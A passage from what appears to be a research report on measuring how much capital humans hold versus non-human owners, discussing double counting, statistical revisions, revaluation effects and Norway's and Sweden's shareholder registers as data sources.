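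Combining book and market values can also count the same gain twice. Alstadsæter, Jacob and colleagues describe how this happens in Norway, where companies record the listed shares they own at market prices, in *Accounting for Business Income in Measuring Top Income Shares* (2016, revised December 2025). Suppose a holding company owns 30 percent of a listed company that earns 100 and keeps the money. If the listed company's market value rises by 100, the holding company's books show a gain of 30, and its owner is also assigned 30 of the listed company's profit. Adding the two gives 60. Alstadsæter and colleagues repeated their calculation without the retained earnings of listed companies and got almost the same results, so the error was small in their case.

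Treating unnamed owners as non-human would make the estimated human-held share far too low. Pober's *What we don't know about corporate ownership* looked for the people behind the ten largest shareholders of 500 multinational companies and found the real owners for only 5.8 percent of 4,973 ownership chains. But more than 80 percent of these shareholders were institutional investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which mostly invest other people's savings, so the 5.8 percent is not an estimate of the share that people own. If the estimated human-held share jumps when a register improves, the earlier estimate may have counted unnamed owners as non-human.

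Statistical revisions can be larger than the changes a researcher is looking for. In December 2025 the ONS, Britain's statistical office, lowered its estimate of household net worth in 2024 by £297.5 billion, mostly because of lower estimates for land and buildings. The revision was larger than that year's growth in household net worth, £217.7 billion, and about twice the preliminary estimate of growth in 2025, £146.1 billion. The estimate of total UK net worth rose from £13.0 trillion to £13.1 trillion at the same time, so the household share fell from about 85 to 82 percent. Anyone who compared an old figure with a new one might have mistaken the revision for three years of decline at one percentage point a year.

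Changes in method can have even larger effects. *Flawed revision wipes £2 trillion off estimates of household wealth*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, describes a 14 percent cut in the official estimate of household wealth for 2018 to 2020. A new way of valuing future pension income removed £2.3 trillion, while two other changes partly offset each other. The institute considers the pension change a mistake. In the invented economy, a 14 percent cut would remove 112 from household wealth, as much as 14 years of decline at 8 a year.

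A revision is fairly easy to recognise because it usually also changes the figures for earlier years. The researcher should save every release and compare old and new estimates for the same date before comparing different dates. The Federal Reserve has no fixed revision schedule, so she should check American figures this way every quarter. When statisticians move assets between sectors, as they did with hedge funds, she should recalculate the earlier years on the new basis.

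A stock-market fall is harder to separate from a change in ownership. Suppose falling share prices reduce household wealth in the invented economy from 800 to 740, while government and nonprofits own no shares. Total capital falls from 1,000 to 940, and households' portion drops from 80 to 78.7 percent even though no assets were sold. Real price changes are often of this size or larger. FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Net Worth, Revaluation (HHNOWTA027N)* shows that price changes added $18.8 trillion to the net worth of US households and nonprofits in 2021 and removed $7.9 trillion in 2022.

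National accountants split the change in the value of a holding into parts:

$$\Delta W=T+R+V$$

Here $T$ is net purchases, $R$ is the effect of price changes, and $V$ covers disaster losses and changes in data or definitions. In the example, $R$ is −60 and the other two are zero, so no ownership has changed hands.

The estimate should include $R$ as well as purchases, because the human-held share can also fall when non-human owners earn higher returns, as in the dual-economy scenario. The researcher should publish one series at current prices and another that values every year's holdings at first-year prices. A decline in both would be much stronger evidence of a transfer than a decline at current prices alone.

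### Where to try it first

Norway is probably the best place to start. According to the EU Tax Observatory, its shareholder register lists every shareholder in Norwegian companies and their exact stake at year-end. Each resident has a personal number that links these stakes to tax records. Norway also has a central property register and estimates the market value of real estate every year for tax purposes.

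Economists have already used the link to trace ownership nationally. In 2011 the register covered 213,484 companies, whose direct shareholders were 689,050 people and 90,590 companies. Alstadsæter and colleagues followed ownership through up to ten layers of companies and allocated profits to the people at the end of each chain. Their main results were similar when they used only two layers, which is encouraging for countries that can trace only short chains.

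According to Aaberge and colleagues, the roughly 3,700 people in the top 0.1 percent of incomes in 2018 each owned about four companies directly, but about 40 when indirect stakes are included. Counting only direct stakes would understate the income share of the top 0.01 percent by around 65 percent.

Norway's 2006 tax reform was a useful test of the method. It introduced a tax on dividends to individuals but left dividends between companies untaxed. In the last months of 2005, more than 8 percent of Norwegian shareholders moved their shares into new holding companies. Counting only the shares in people's own names would have shown an abrupt fall in human ownership. Alstadsæter and colleagues traced the holding companies to their owners, so they could still assign the profits to the same people.

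They also used the register to check a common shortcut, which divides companies' undistributed profits among people in proportion to the dividends they receive. The shortcut greatly understated the income of the richest groups. Researchers can rarely compare imputed values with the true ones, as they could here, and the result supports Manski's caution about filling gaps with plausible guesses.

The Norwegian data still have gaps. The register records only the immediate owner when that owner is foreign, so a Norwegian who holds shares through a Luxembourg company may appear in the data as a foreigner. Foreign shareholders account for about 11 percent of the accumulated retained earnings of Norwegian companies. Wealth that Norwegians hide abroad is missing too. Ring and colleagues also had no data linking pension funds to their individual members, but this gap matters less for estimating the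 human-held share.

These studies measured income, so measuring capital would require repeating the tracing with the companies' market value and reporting what the studies left unallocated. Ring and colleagues already allocate retained earnings to individuals, the government and foreign owners, so adding a line for foundations and other ownerless entities should be feasible. Norway's separate beneficial ownership register could help to classify the remaining companies. Open Ownership's *A brief assessment of the usability of Norway's beneficial ownership register* found that the register uses official company identifiers and keeps historical records.

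Sweden has no complete share register, but Ring and colleagues came close to one using tax forms. Active owners of closely held companies file a form every year, and another form reports each person's dividends from listed companies. For stakes between companies, the data cover only holdings of 20 percent or more. Ring and colleagues found that the resulting ownership shares in unlisted companies correlated almost perfectly with those in a commercial database.

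Sweden and Norway have about two decades of data linking companies to their owners, enough to look for a trend. Economists have made the same links for one year in France and the Netherlands (2016) and in the United States (2019). Those years could serve as baselines, but measuring a change would require data for another year.

None of this linked data shows who directs the capital, but Norway may have a chance to change that. Its tax administration asked for public comments on four options for a new shareholder register (McLoone 2025, *Norway Seeking Comments On Shareholder Register Plans*). Adding a "who decides" field while officials are designing the register would be much easier than adding it later.
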